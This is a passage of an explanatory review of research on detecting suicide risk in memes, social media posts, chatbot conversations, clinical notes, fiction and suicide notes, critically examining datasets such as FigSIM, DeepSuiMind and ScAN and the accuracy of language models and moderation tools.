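Memes are even harder, because their meaning often depends on a picture and a caption together. For FigSIM, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 1,050 of the 1,967 suicide memes they had collected from the Reddit forum r/SuicideMeme, and discarded one. Two annotators, one from psychology and one from computing, independently labelled most of the memes, and a third settled their disagreements.

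The annotators marked 833 of the 1,049 memes (79%) as ironic or sarcastic, 161 as metaphorical and 121 as containing a pun. Some had more than one of these features, and 146 had none. Irony was so common partly because the guidelines counted any meme that paired a happy picture with a dark caption as ironic. Annotators agreed less about figures of speech (average kappa 0.56) than about how severe a meme was (0.65).

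Chen and colleagues based the severity levels on the C-SSRS, but their changes affect the results. Their "suicide planning" includes merely thinking about a method, which a C-SSRS interviewer would place at level 3, below any intent to act. They also added a level for death by suicide.

Of 16 models tested on 208 of the memes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at identifying figures of speech, with a macro F1 of 70.2%. Gemini 3 Pro was best at grading severity, with 71.6% after seeing six labelled examples. Models given only the caption reached about 50% on severity, and those given only the picture reached at most 27%, so most of the usable information was in the words.

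Claude's F1 for irony was 86.7%, lower than the 89.7% a program would have scored by calling every meme ironic, since 169 of the 208 test memes were. Claude's F1 scores of 65.9% for metaphors and 58.0% for puns are better evidence of skill, because labelling every meme as a metaphor or as a pun would score only 27% and 21% respectively.

Chen and colleagues also ran all the memes through three moderation tools: Azure AI Content Safety from Microsoft, OpenAI's moderation service, and Llama Guard 3, an open model from Meta. These are the shares that each tool flagged for suicide or self-harm:

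| Severity, by annotators' labels | Memes | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 30% | 30% | 14% |
| Wish to be dead | 189 | 27% | 31% | 24% |
| Suicidal ideation | 339 | 62% | 39% | 48% |
| Planning | 163 | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Attempt | 167 | 66% | 43% | 58% |
| Death | 30 | 63% | 33% | 50% |

The tools generally flagged the more severe memes more often, but not always. Azure flagged memes with no suicidal severity slightly more often than memes expressing a wish to be dead. Llama Guard flagged only a third of the memes about a death, although there were just 30 of them. FigSIM has no labels for harm to viewers, so these figures don't show which flags were correct. But a platform relying on any one of these tools would leave at least a third of the memes about attempts unflagged.

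### When a figure of speech lowers the grade

Chen and colleagues' main finding is that models underrate severity more often when a meme expresses it figuratively, even when they correctly identify the figure of speech. In the phone meme, a model might identify the battery as a metaphor for the writer but miss that an empty battery and a distant charger suggest a wish to be dead. If so, models need training examples that connect indirect expressions to a level of severity, as well as training to spot metaphors.

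Azure's results offer some support. Azure gives each meme a self-harm score from 0 to 7, and it tended to score figurative memes lower than literal ones that annotators had placed at the same level.

The evidence from Gemini is weaker. Chen and colleagues give underrating rates for only 55 memes, which appear to be the ones that Gemini graded wrongly. The rates therefore show the direction of its mistakes, without showing how often it made them. If those 55 are all its mistakes, we can also work out the share of the whole test set that it underrated:

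| Feature | Underrated, of wrongly graded memes | Underrated, of all test memes |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 29 of 48 (60%) | 29 of 169 (17%) |
| No irony | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
| Metaphor | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| No metaphor | 27 of 49 (55%) | 27 of 176 (15%) |

The difference for metaphor almost disappears in the second column of figures, although metaphor looks like the most serious problem in the first. The difference for irony remains, but it depends on three memes without irony. Chen and colleagues warn that there are too few metaphors and puns for firm comparisons.

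The finding is less certain for two other reasons. The analysis used Claude to identify figures of speech and Gemini to grade severity, so it doesn't directly show one model understanding a metaphor and then misjudging its severity. Some of the underrating may also come from FigSIM's scale. In one example, the annotators labelled a meme "planning" because it referred to a method, while the model labelled it "ideation". The C-SSRS would also classify a method without any intent to act as ideation.

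"Underrated" also means only that a model's grade was lower than the annotators'. Nobody assessed the people who posted the memes. The annotators assumed that each meme indirectly expressed its poster's own thoughts unless it indicated otherwise, so a meme reposted for a laugh received the same grade as one the poster meant. All the memes came from one forum, where people expect jokes about suicide. The results are a reason to be suspicious of low scores for figurative posts, but operators can't use them to estimate how many people at risk receive such scores.

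### Ideation without suicide words

Some messages suggest suicidal thoughts without a joke, metaphor or mention of death. "I've given the cat to my sister and cancelled everything after June" could come from someone preparing to die or someone moving abroad. Such indirect messages could be an important source of missed cases.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built a test for indirect expressions called DeepSuiMind. A language model wrote all 1,308 of its texts, in four steps:

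1. The researchers chose a pattern of thought, such as seeing everything as a total success or a total failure, or associating oneself with death.
2. They replaced direct references to death with indirect ones, such as staring at a blank screen.
3. They added a situation, such as losing a job when a factory closes.
4. The language model wrote a text from these elements, and the researchers kept it only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

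Eight language models then replied to the texts, and GPT-4 judged the replies. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance, and encourage real-world support. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave suitable replies to 86% of the texts, and Llama 3.1 70B to 36%.

Li and colleagues conclude that most of the models struggled to detect implicit ideation, but their test measures the quality of advice more directly than detection. A model could recognise the danger but fail the test because it didn't suggest seeing anyone, or miss the danger but pass because it recommends therapy to everybody.

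In a second version of the test, the researchers warned the models that the person had "existential concerns" and instructed them to respond carefully. Six of the eight models then gave fewer suitable replies, and DeepSeek-R1's share fell from 61% to 34%. But seven of the eight gave fewer replies that the researchers counted as harmful, meaning that GPT-4 scored them below 60 out of 100. The models may have become more cautious without meeting all the conditions for a suitable reply. The warning was itself rather indirect, since it didn't mention suicide.

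A machine wrote every text in DeepSuiMind to a set formula, so the results may not carry over to what people write. The texts average about 250 tokens (words or parts of words), much longer than a typical message to a friend, and the formula may produce patterns that a model can learn. DeepSuiMind also has no harmless texts for comparison, such as one by a laid-off factory worker who is miserable but not suicidal.

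That gap makes results from newer models difficult to interpret. Song and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to classify the 1,605 indirect posts they had used to test BERT, which were a version of DeepSuiMind. GPT-5 labelled 52% as suicidal when prompted for a balanced expert judgement and 99% when prompted to treat subtle signs as suicidal. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini labelled 94% as suicidal with the balanced prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5 may have missed about half of the cases, or it may have reasonably declined to infer suicidal thoughts from texts that never mention them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test that includes matching harmless texts.

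All these models have successors. One tool for testing them is VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checks VERA-MH against human judgement.

### A second opinion on unclear posts

Large language models are better suited to indirect language than small classifiers are, but running them on every post is expensive. Song and colleagues' two-stage system reserves them for difficult cases. BERT first scores each post, and the system accepts the result if the post is short and the score is clearly high or low. All other posts go to a second stage, for which the researchers tried two designs.

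In the first method, a language model judges the post three times, with a cautious, a sceptical and a balanced prompt, and BERT breaks any tie. In the second method, a language model fills in a form about the post. The model records whether the writer expresses suicidal intent, mentions a plan, uses a metaphor or says goodbye, rates the writer's distress, and gives a short reason. Simpler classifiers then combine the answers with BERT's score. They use the reason's length in characters but not its wording.

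Recording metaphor and intent separately is sensible, since a post can have both. However, the sample answer in the prompt describes a homework joke as metaphorical and without intent. This single example may teach the model that metaphor rules out intent, and it could then misclassify the phone meme.

On the Reddit posts, the design with the form raised BERT's F1 slightly, from 97.4% to 98.0%. On the posts that reached the second stage, the three-prompt vote had a slightly lower F1 than BERT, 96.6% against 97.2%. On DeepSuiMind, both designs improved on BERT's recall of 88.5%, reaching 99.4% with the form and 99.9% with the vote. The number of extra false alarms that came with this improvement is unknown.

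Song and colleagues say that their system significantly lowers the cost of using language models. BERT alone classified 15,681 of the 23,200 Reddit test posts (68%), leaving 7,519 for the second stage. The form needs one language model request for each of these, about a third as many as checking every post once. The vote needs three requests per post, or 22,557 in total, which is almost as many as checking every post once. It therefore saves little money unless the alternative is checking every post three times.

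The first stage could also discard the messages that most need the second. If BERT doesn't recognise an indirect disclosure, it may give it a confidently low score, and a short message with such a score never reaches the language model. The message about the cat, for example, is short and contains no word that BERT would associate with suicide. The DeepSuiMind test could not expose this problem because every text in it went to the second stage. An operator could estimate how often this happens by also sending the second stage a random sample of the posts that BERT classifies as harmless, and having a person read any on which the two stages disagree.

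## Quotation, reporting and denial, in posts and clinical notes

Some posts about suicide are sincere and literal but reveal little about how the writer feels now, because the suicidal thoughts were someone else's or are in the past. Clinical notes pose the same difficulty, and they often record that the patient denied having suicidal thoughts. In both, a program has to work out who had the thoughts and when.

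### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who writes "I want to die" normally uses those words, and someone who quotes them from a friend or a song mentions them. Here are four invented posts:

- Lyric: "'Let me fall asleep and never wake', can't get this chorus out of my head."
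- Friend's message: "Priya just texted me 'I don't want to be alive any more'. What do I say back?"
- News item: "The coroner ruled on Tuesday that the councillor's death was a suicide."
- Prevention post: "If you're thinking 'everyone would be better off without me', please talk to someone. I'm around all evening."

| Post | Whose thought or act | When | Who may need help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyric | The voice in the song | No particular time | Unknown |
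| Friend's message | Priya | Now | Priya, and perhaps the writer |
| News item | The councillor | In the past | Nobody the post identifies |
| Prevention post | Any reader who recognises the thought | Possibly now | That reader |

Only the second post shows that a particular person, Priya, is having suicidal thoughts now, and someone else wrote it. A system that looks only for risk to the writer will classify the post as harmless and miss the risk to Priya. A system that reacts to the quoted words may offer the writer help meant for Priya.

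Quotation marks are a poor guide to risk, because people often leave them out of informal posts and also quote words they agree with. A post quoting a lyric about suicide becomes a possible disclosure if the writer adds "same, honestly". A program therefore has to determine both whose words they are and whether the writer shares the thought.

### How well language models tell them apart

The most direct test of this skill used other kinds of harmful speech. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, gave language models hateful or false statements, along with replies that repeat such claims in order to oppose them. The models had to decide whether each text used or mentioned the claim and, as a separate task, whether it was hate speech or misinformation. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall:

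| GPT-4's results | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions mistaken for uses | 20% | 23% |
| Uses mistaken for mentions | 4% | 4% |
| Opposing replies flagged as harmful | 9% | 10% |
| Opposing replies flagged, with a prompt teaching the distinction | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful statements caught, without the prompt | 80% | 92% |
| Harmful statements caught, with the prompt | 78% | 90% |

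GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies in which it had mistaken a mention for a use, compared with 5% of those in which it had correctly identified the mention. It also flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that didn't, although the published figures imply that only 20 replies had any. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use exact quotation to distance themselves from especially severe language.

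The prompt that reduced these errors included a definition of the distinction between using and mentioning harmful language, examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. It also included the rule that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful. That rule is safe for replies written to oppose a claim, but riskier when assessing suicide risk, because a quoted lyric can be a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. GPT-4 also did better when a reply contained strong words of disagreement, such as "lies" or "fake", which rarely accompany a lyric or a coroner's verdict.

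Newer models still have trouble. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models one moderation rule at a time. The first rule was to flag offensive wording but ignore mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. In both datasets with an error breakdown, all four models flagged far too much under this rule. The second rule was to flag harmful intent and ignore quotation and neutral reporting. On a dataset of posts about self-harm, drugs and sex, GPT-5.2 was right 92% of the time under the second rule but found only 38% of the posts with harmful intent.

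Some of these errors may be in the labels, which Zhang and colleagues calculated from another model's scores. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority view of five human annotators matched the labels 82% of the time for the first rule and 84% for the second. The results also combine self-harm with the other subjects, and intent to harm is different from a wish to die.

The test on suicide posts is smaller and less direct. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, collected 8,346 Bluesky posts containing suicide-related terms. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, labelled each post by whether it expressed the writer's own suicidal ideation. Two annotators without clinical training then labelled 276 of the posts, under rules that excluded news, campaigning, condolences, quotations, jokes and talk about other people.

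Llama labelled 38 of those 276 posts as suicidal ideation, and the annotators agreed with 36 (a precision of 95%). It missed another 29, so its recall was 55%. That figure is probably too low for the whole collection, because posts that Llama labelled as ideation made up 14% of the sample but 26% of the collection. If each label were wrong as often in the collection as in the sample, recall would be about 73%. The posts it missed included indirect wishes to die and quoted statements that the annotators thought expressed the writer's own feelings.

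The same model made the opposite mistake when asked to find people disclosing any mental health problem. Out of 250 posts, it wrongly labelled 110 as personal disclosures and missed only one real disclosure. Many of the 110 were awareness campaigns, messages of support or comments about public figures. A model that handles prevention posts well in one task may not do so in another.

### Writing on behalf of someone else

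Many labelling schemes have no suitable class for a post about a friend in danger, such as the one about Priya. Chhetri and colleagues would label it negative, along with the news item. The rubric in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* puts discussion of a celebrity's suicide in the non-suicidal class, but neither of its two class descriptions covers concern for a friend.

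A Russian project, *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026), requires a text's content to relate to its author. Its guidelines accept a quoted break-up message because the author evidently received it. By that reasoning, Priya's message might also qualify, although the suicidal thought is hers. Labels need to distinguish what happened to a writer from what the writer thinks.

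Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) come closer to a solution in *PsyGUARD*, which sorts 14,800 Chinese texts into 11 categories for use in online counselling. One category includes people seeking help for a suicidal friend or relative, but it also covers curiosity and philosophical questions about suicide, so the label alone doesn't show whether anyone is in danger. RoBERTa, a BERT variant, was the better of the two pre-trained classifiers they tested, but it was oversensitive to certain words and confused some of these texts with ones about the writer's own suicidal thoughts.

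Qiu and colleagues also assume that a writer who threatens suicide if a partner leaves doesn't mean it, so they class the threat as aggression towards others. This is risky, because a threat can put pressure on someone and still be sincere.

A prompt can also cause a model to confuse offering help with being at risk. In their most cautious prompt for GPT-5, Song and colleagues list offers of help as a sign of suicide risk, because helpers may be hiding their own pain. Some are, but a system that followed this rule would flag almost every volunteer who wrote a prevention post.

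A separate label for the subject would show that the thought in the post is Priya's. The writer needs advice on what to say to her and how to get urgent help. A standard message that assumes the writer is suicidal would do little to help either of them.

### Reading a clinical note step by step

Clinical notes contain fewer jokes, but they are full of other people's suicides, old attempts and answers of "no". Here is an invented note dated 20 May, in which "pt" means patient, "SI" means suicidal ideation and "passive SI" means a wish to be dead without any thought of acting on it:

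1. Sister worried after pt texted her "I'm done with everything".
2. Pt denies SI today.
3. Had thoughts of suicide in March, before starting treatment.
4. Attempted suicide in 2014.
5. Father died by suicide.
6. Cannot exclude passive SI.
7. Copied from 3 March: "Reports SI most days."
8. Suicidal ideation: [ ] yes [x] no

A program first has to find the relevant phrases. A search for "SI" and words beginning with "suicid" finds lines 2 to 8 but misses the text message in line 1. In other notes it will also find the "SI joint", which is in the pelvis.

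The next step is to identify what is negated and where the negation ends. "Denies" in line 2 applies to "SI". In "denies SI but feels her family would be better off without her", the negation ends at "but". Line 8 is a screening template, which contains the words "suicidal ideation" and "yes" whatever the patient answered. If the tick is lost when the hospital exports its records as plain text, nobody can recover the answer from that line.

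The program then looks for the subject, which in a clinical note is the patient unless a word such as "father" indicates otherwise. A mistake here would attribute a relative's act to the patient, although the family history may still matter to a clinician assessing risk.

Working out when each statement applied is harder. Lines 3 and 4 give dates, but line 7 is copied from an earlier note. A program that gives every sentence the date of its note will treat "Reports SI most days" as a statement about 20 May, and may count the March episode twice. Comparing the sentence with earlier notes would show when it first appeared.

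Finally, the program judges certainty. Line 6 contains "cannot", which a crude rule would treat as a negation, but the clinician is expressing doubt. The finished reading looks like this:

| Line | Negated | Whose | When | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Patient | 20 May | Patient's answer |
| 3 | No | Patient | March | Stated |
| 4 | No | Patient | 2014 | Stated |
| 5 | No | Father | Undated | Stated |
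| 6 | No | Patient | 20 May | Doubtful |
| 7 | No | Patient | 3 March | Stated, then copied |
| 8 | Yes | Patient | 20 May | Ticked box |

The patient has attempted suicide before, had suicidal thoughts about two months ago and denies them today, and the clinician isn't sure. Labelling the whole note "suicidal" or "not suicidal" would lose most of this information.

### ScAN and the misread denials

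Hospitals need a way to read clinical notes because their diagnosis codes miss much of the suicidal ideation and many of the attempts recorded. Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022), in *ScAN*, cite an estimate that the codes capture only 3% of recorded ideation and 19% of recorded attempts.

Early systems relied on hand-written rules or small sets of labelled examples. Rawat and colleagues describe one team that wrote rules to mark suicidality in a document as positive, negative or unknown. Another team trained a classifier on 500 examples, tested it on 500 more, and used a rule to remove negated events. A third had only 112 examples of attempts and 49 of ideation. Most of these teams worked on private records, and they prepared their data differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

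ScAN is a public alternative, although researchers need training and a signed agreement to read the underlying notes. It covers 12,759 notes from 697 stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, all with diagnosis codes that suggested a suicide attempt. One trained annotator marked 19,690 passages about attempts or ideation. A senior physician independently labelled 330 of the notes and agreed with the annotator on 85% of sentences.

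Rawat and colleagues then trained a two-part system based on RoBERTa. The first part searches the notes in blocks of 20 sentences for evidence of ideation or an attempt, with 79% precision and 87% recall. The second part combines the evidence into a judgement about the whole hospital stay. This makes sense because a later note can correct an earlier one, for example when doctors first record an attempt and then decide it was an accident.

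For attempts, the system reached a precision of 81% and a recall of 93%. It had more trouble with ideation:

| Ideation during the stay, by annotators' labels | System: present | System: denied or ruled out | System: not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 41 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Denied or ruled out | 27 | 4 | 4 | 35 |
| Not mentioned | 15 | 4 | 338 | 357 |
| Total | 83 | 10 | 343 | 436 |

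Recall for ideation was also 93%, but precision was only 49%. Of the 42 false alarms, 27 came from stays in which the patient had denied ideation or a clinician had ruled it out. Rawat and colleagues found that many of these patients had been suicidal before the attempt but were no longer so in hospital, so the system had detected real suicidal thoughts but assigned them to the wrong time. Such errors might not matter to a doctor, since someone who has just attempted suicide needs an assessment anyway, but they would badly inflate a researcher's count of patients with current ideation.

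Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Before the Labels* that the dataset encourages this confusion. They searched 15,585 of the marked passages for words that signal negation, the past or uncertainty. Of the 897 passages labelled as present ideation, 27.8% contained a word signalling the past. A classifier trained on these passages could learn to treat old ideation as current, although Garg and colleagues did not train one to check. The 27.8% is not an error rate, because a sentence such as "history of depression, now suicidal" mentions the past and still describes the present.

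They also criticise how the system handles doubt about attempts. ScAN has separate labels for "negative" and "unsure", but Rawat and colleagues merged the two before training because there were few negative examples and the hospital generally lets the patient go home in both cases. The dataset contains 170 negative passages about attempts and 2,738 unsure ones, so 94% of the merged class is unsure. A doctor who reads the result as "no attempt" would usually be treating an unsure case as a negative one.

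### Why a denial does not rule out risk

Even if a program reads line 2 of the invented note perfectly, it can establish only that the patient answered "no" to a particular clinician on 20 May. The patient may have been telling the truth, or may have hidden suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of having to stay in hospital. Suicidal thoughts also come and go, so an honest answer can be out of date within days. Some people deny having suicidal thoughts and later die by suicide.

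A patient's answer also depends on how the question was worded, and clinical notes usually record only the answer. Garg and colleagues cite research in which healthcare professionals asked about suicide in ways that can invite a denial. "You're not having any thoughts of hurting yourself, are you?" is much easier to answer with "no" than "Have you had thoughts of killing yourself?" Another study they cite found that mental health professionals differ in how consistently they assess suicidal thoughts, partly because some are less comfortable working with suicidal people.

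A system should therefore store "denied on 20 May" separately from "not asked" and "no ideation". The denial is evidence, and ignoring it would produce many false alarms like those in ScAN. But it shouldn't lead the system to disregard the sister's worry, the ideation in March or the clinician's doubt, which are all in the same note.

Chatbot designers have to make a similar decision. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the company that makes the mental health chatbot Ash, used a language model to check conversations for suicidal ideation and self-harm. They instructed the model not to flag ideation that is clearly in the past unless something suggests current risk. They also cautioned that a user's denial does not rule out real danger, but told the model to treat a promise not to act as strong protection. The model should usually override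 that promise only if the user is planning an attempt, acts in ways that contradict it, or seems to be getting rapidly worse.

That rule treats a denial of intent much like a denial of ideation. Someone who writes "I think about it every night but I'd never do it" has denied intent but disclosed ideation, probably at level 2 of the C-SSRS. Under the prompt, the model could leave this person unflagged if they were engaging with the chatbot and seeking help. The rule may spare people an unwanted crisis message, but a service that wanted to detect all suicidal ideation would need a different one.

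Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The model had flagged those six and five other conversations. Six cases are too few to estimate recall precisely (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%) or to test a rule about denials. The clinicians also used the definition from the company's routine reviews, so their agreement with the model doesn't test whether that definition is good.

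### From medical records to posts and chat

The basic steps work outside hospitals. Any system can look for negation, identify who is being described, separate past from present and keep a category for doubt. In "my brother was suicidal last year but he's fine now", these steps show that the suicidal thoughts were the brother's and are probably over. The method for copied text could also help, because a shared post may contain words that somebody wrote years earlier.

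Other techniques depend on the form of a medical record. A program can assume that a note is about the patient, look for a heading such as "Family history", and check the date of each entry. Wording also differs between sections of hospital records. Garg and colleagues found no marker of negation, the past or uncertainty in 84% of ScAN's passages from discharge summaries, compared with 50% of those from histories of the present illness. Posts have no such sections, and they are most likely about the writer unless a quotation or a name suggests someone else.

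Denials also work differently online. In a clinic, "denies SI" normally records the answer to a routine question. Someone who posts "I'm not suicidal, I just don't see the point of next year" may be denying it unprompted, perhaps because they expect people to worry. A rule designed for clinical notes would correctly detect the negation, but a moderator should pay more attention to the second half of the sentence.

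Unlike a hospital search tool or a moderator's classifier, a chatbot can ask the user for clarification. If a user types "I don't want to be alive any more" without quotation marks, the chatbot can ask whether the words are their own. If they are someone else's, it can ask whether that person is alone and help the user reach them.

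## Fiction, poetry and literary discussion

A chatbot can ask whether a sentence is the user's own or someone else's, but when the user is writing a story, the answer may be both. Here are four invented texts of the kinds that a system has to distinguish:

- Analysis of a published work: "The lighthouse keeper stops wanting to live in chapter two, but nobody notices until chapter nine. Is the author blaming the village?"
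- Fiction: "'I am tired of being alive,' said the lighthouse keeper, and she went back to her soup."
- A poem in the first person: "I have lent my coat to the winter / and I do not want it back."
- The writer described through a character: "My story is about a girl who sits at the back in maths and doesn't want to be alive. She hasn't told anyone, because who would she tell?"

The question about the village is the easiest to recognise, because it mentions chapters and an author and is about how the book works. It reveals roughly as little about its writer's state of mind as a news report would. The line about the soup is also fairly clear, since it has a narrator and a character whose speech is in quotation marks.

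The poem and the story about the girl in maths are much harder to judge. Critics call the "I" of a poem its speaker, and they don't assume that the speaker is the poet. Whoever wrote the lines about winter may be perfectly well. The girl in the story is "she", but she may be the writer. A classifier that had learned from a suicide forum to treat "I" as a sign of disclosure could therefore score the poem higher than the story, even if only the story's writer is at risk.

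Realistic detail doesn't establish whether a text is fiction or a true account either. A good writer can invent convincing details, such as where a character sits. Someone describing their own experience may change true details for fear of being recognised. Some texts also mix fiction with real experience. A novelist may be drawing on a crisis from 20 years ago, and a pupil may start a class exercise and find halfway through that she is writing about herself.

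### Signs outside the text

Suppose Aisha and Cara hand in the same paragraph about a girl in a maths lesson. Aisha is well and got the idea from a television series, while Cara is hiding suicidal thoughts and based the girl on herself. A classifier that sees only the paragraph has to give both submissions the same score.

Their English teacher has more evidence. If the whole class had to write about a lonely character, the subject is less surprising than if Cara chose it herself. The teacher may know where Cara sits, that she has stopped eating lunch with her friends, or that her stories used to be about dragons. How a writer shares a text can also help. Posting a story to a writing group for comments is different from sending it to one friend at 2 a.m. with no explanation.

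In a conversation, the questions a writer asks about a story may reveal more than the story itself. Aisha might ask whether the ending is too sudden. Cara might ask what someone could say to make the girl feel better, and then switch from "she" to "I". These signs are based more on common sense than on established findings, and all of them can mislead. Aisha, for example, might also ask what would comfort her character.

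Annotators have to make the same judgement with less information. For *Online suicide prevention through optimised text classification*, Desmet and Hoste (2017) worked with a Flemish suicide prevention centre to label Dutch posts from a social network popular with teenagers. Trained crisis responders first decided whether a post was about suicide in the literal sense. They could then tick any of four boxes to show that a personal post contained the writer's own text, a joke, fiction or quoted text. Only non-fictional personal posts with evidence of suicidal thoughts or plans counted as severe.

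Separate boxes are better than a single label, because a post can be part fiction and part personal account. But the rule for severe posts depends on annotators recognising fiction. If they marked the story about the girl in maths as fictional, Cara's post could not be labelled severe, however ill she was.

In a test on 100 posts, three annotators agreed well on which ones concerned suicide (average kappa 0.86) but much less on which were severe (0.58). Desmet and Hoste found that posts about unspecified other people often caused confusion. An invented example is "Some people get so tired that they stop wanting to be here." Some annotators took such statements to be about people in general and rated the risk as low, while others suspected that the writers meant themselves. When in doubt, the team chose the more pessimistic label. This is reasonable for a prevention centre, but a classifier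 trained on those labels may learn to treat general remarks about despair as statements about the writer.

### Genuine and simulated suicide notes

The closest thing to an experiment on whether wording can separate fiction from real intent is a comparison of real and simulated suicide notes. In the 1950s, the American researchers Shneidman and Farberow worked through the Los Angeles County coroner to obtain 33 notes by men who had killed themselves. They asked 33 other men, matched by characteristics such as age and occupation, to write the note they would leave if they were going to take their own lives. The second set of notes was in effect first-person fiction. Researchers have reused these 66 notes ever since.

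Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues (2008), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes*, asked five mental health professionals to sort 66 notes into genuine and simulated ones. They also trained several programs on features such as words, parts of speech and how easy the notes were to read. The professionals were right 71% of the time and the best program 78%, a difference of about five notes, which was not statistically significant.

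Two years later, a larger group of readers did worse. Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, recruited 11 professionals and 31 psychiatrists in training. Their summary and their table of results give slightly different figures:

| Who classified the notes | Correct, in the summary | Correct, in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists in training | 49% | 51% |
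| Mental health professionals | 63% | 61% |
| Best program | 78% | 74% |

Half the notes were genuine, so the trainees did about as well as random guessing. The researchers report that the best program was significantly more accurate than the professionals. But they tested the programs by repeatedly resampling the same 66 notes, which shows that the result is stable for this collection but gives little evidence of how the program would do on another.

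Pestian and colleagues suggest that the readers concentrated on emotional content and the programs on structure. In the 2008 study, adding emotional labels made the programs less accurate, although emotions were the professionals' main source of evidence. The features selected most often in 2010 included "Mary", "Tom" and "Smith", which replaced real names in the notes. A volunteer imagining the situation has less reason to name people than someone writing to their own family, so the programs may have been detecting a real audience more than suicidal intent.

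Jones and Bennell (2007), in *The Development and Validation of Statistical Prediction Rules*, tried to find a simpler rule that the police could use when a death might be a disguised murder. They compared nine features of genuine and simulated suicide notes. The genuine notes were longer (105 words on average against 65) but had shorter sentences, and they contained about twice as many affectionate words, such as "love" and "dear". Giving a reason did not distinguish the two groups, as 26 of the genuine notes and 27 of the simulated ones gave one. A rule based only on sentence length and affectionate words classified 68% of the notes correctly in cross-validation, about the same as a rule using all nine features.

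In *Genuine and simulated suicide notes*, Ioannou and Debowska (2014) analysed 33 genuine and 33 simulated notes and found expressions of love and apologies at the core of both kinds.

Knowing what to look for helps readers only a little. Bennell, Jones and Taylor (2011), in *Determining the Authenticity of Suicide Notes*, gave students 20 of the notes and measured their performance by AUC (0.5 is guessing). In their first experiment, students who knew about the two useful features did no better than those who didn't, and both groups were at chance level. The second experiment gave four groups increasing amounts of training:

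| Training | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Told to use only sentence length and affection | 0.57 |
| Also given worked examples and feedback | 0.64 |
| Also given exact cut-off values | 0.55 |
| Statistical rule, for comparison | 0.73 |

The cut-off values made the students less accurate because they suited the other 46 notes better than the 20 in the test. Untrained students also had mistaken expectations; 88% thought that giving a reason was typical of a genuine note. Bennell and colleagues describe an earlier study in which police officers performed at chance level.

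These results give a teacher reason to doubt their own reading of a poem. If most readers can barely tell a real suicide note from a volunteer's imitation, they are unlikely to do much better with two lines about a coat. However, the students were not clinicians, and a stranger's short note is harder to interpret than a poem by a pupil the teacher has taught for a year.

### Why the experiment does not detect risk

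It would be easy to read "78% accurate on suicide notes" as meaning that a program can recognise a suicidal person. Applying the rule to ordinary messages shows why it doesn't. Bennell and colleagues' version, which they derived from the 46 notes outside their test, is:

score = 0.57 − 0.10 × (average words per sentence) + 0.29 × (number of affectionate words)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

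They describe the result as the probability that a note is simulated, but with these signs it must be the probability that a note is genuine, because short sentences and affection raise it. The table applies the formula to the averages for the two kinds of note, to the present disclosure from earlier ("I keep thinking about killing myself and I haven't told anyone") and to an invented birthday message ("Happy birthday, darling. I love you. See you at six."):

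| Text | Words per sentence | Affectionate words | Score | Probability of "genuine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average genuine note | 13.36 | 3.91 | 0.37 | 59% |
| Average simulated note | 16.87 | 1.85 | −0.58 | 36% |
| Present disclosure | 11 | 0 | −0.53 | 37% |
| Birthday message | 3.33 | 2 | 0.82 | 69% |

The rule rates the birthday message as more like a genuine suicide note than the disclosure is. The rule was only meant to compare one supposed suicide note with another, so this result isn't a fault in it. *Assessment of supervised classifiers for the task of detecting messages* points out that the collection contains no messages about anything else, so a program trained on it can't learn to find suicidal messages among ordinary ones.

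The choice of volunteers creates another problem. Shneidman excluded anyone with a suspected personality disorder or a tendency towards morbid thoughts. He asked them to write about the happiest day of their lives instead, then discarded what they wrote. This was humane, but it meant he was comparing men who had died with men who were well. A living person with suicidal thoughts, a novelist who was once suicidal and Cara all fall outside both groups.

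Jones and Bennell list further limits. The volunteers had little at stake, which may be one reason their notes were short. Someone forging a note to hide a murder would be under great pressure. The genuine notes date from 1945 to 1953, and people may write differently now. At most about 30% of people who die by suicide leave a note. White Protestant men wrote all the genuine notes in the collection, so a school would have little reason to trust the findings when reading a teenage girl's short story.

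Later researchers have tried to add what the old collection lacks. *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model* describes a classifier for three kinds of text: suicide notes, last statements by prisoners, and posts with no obvious reference to suicide. The third kind tests whether the classifier wrongly flags ordinary writing. But the researchers had too few genuine notes, so they added online posts by people who may still be alive. They justified merging the two sources by showing that most of the language features they measured were similar, although the sources differed in emotion and informal language. A classifier trained on this mixture puts final messages and disclosures from living people in the same category, even though the two may need quite different responses.

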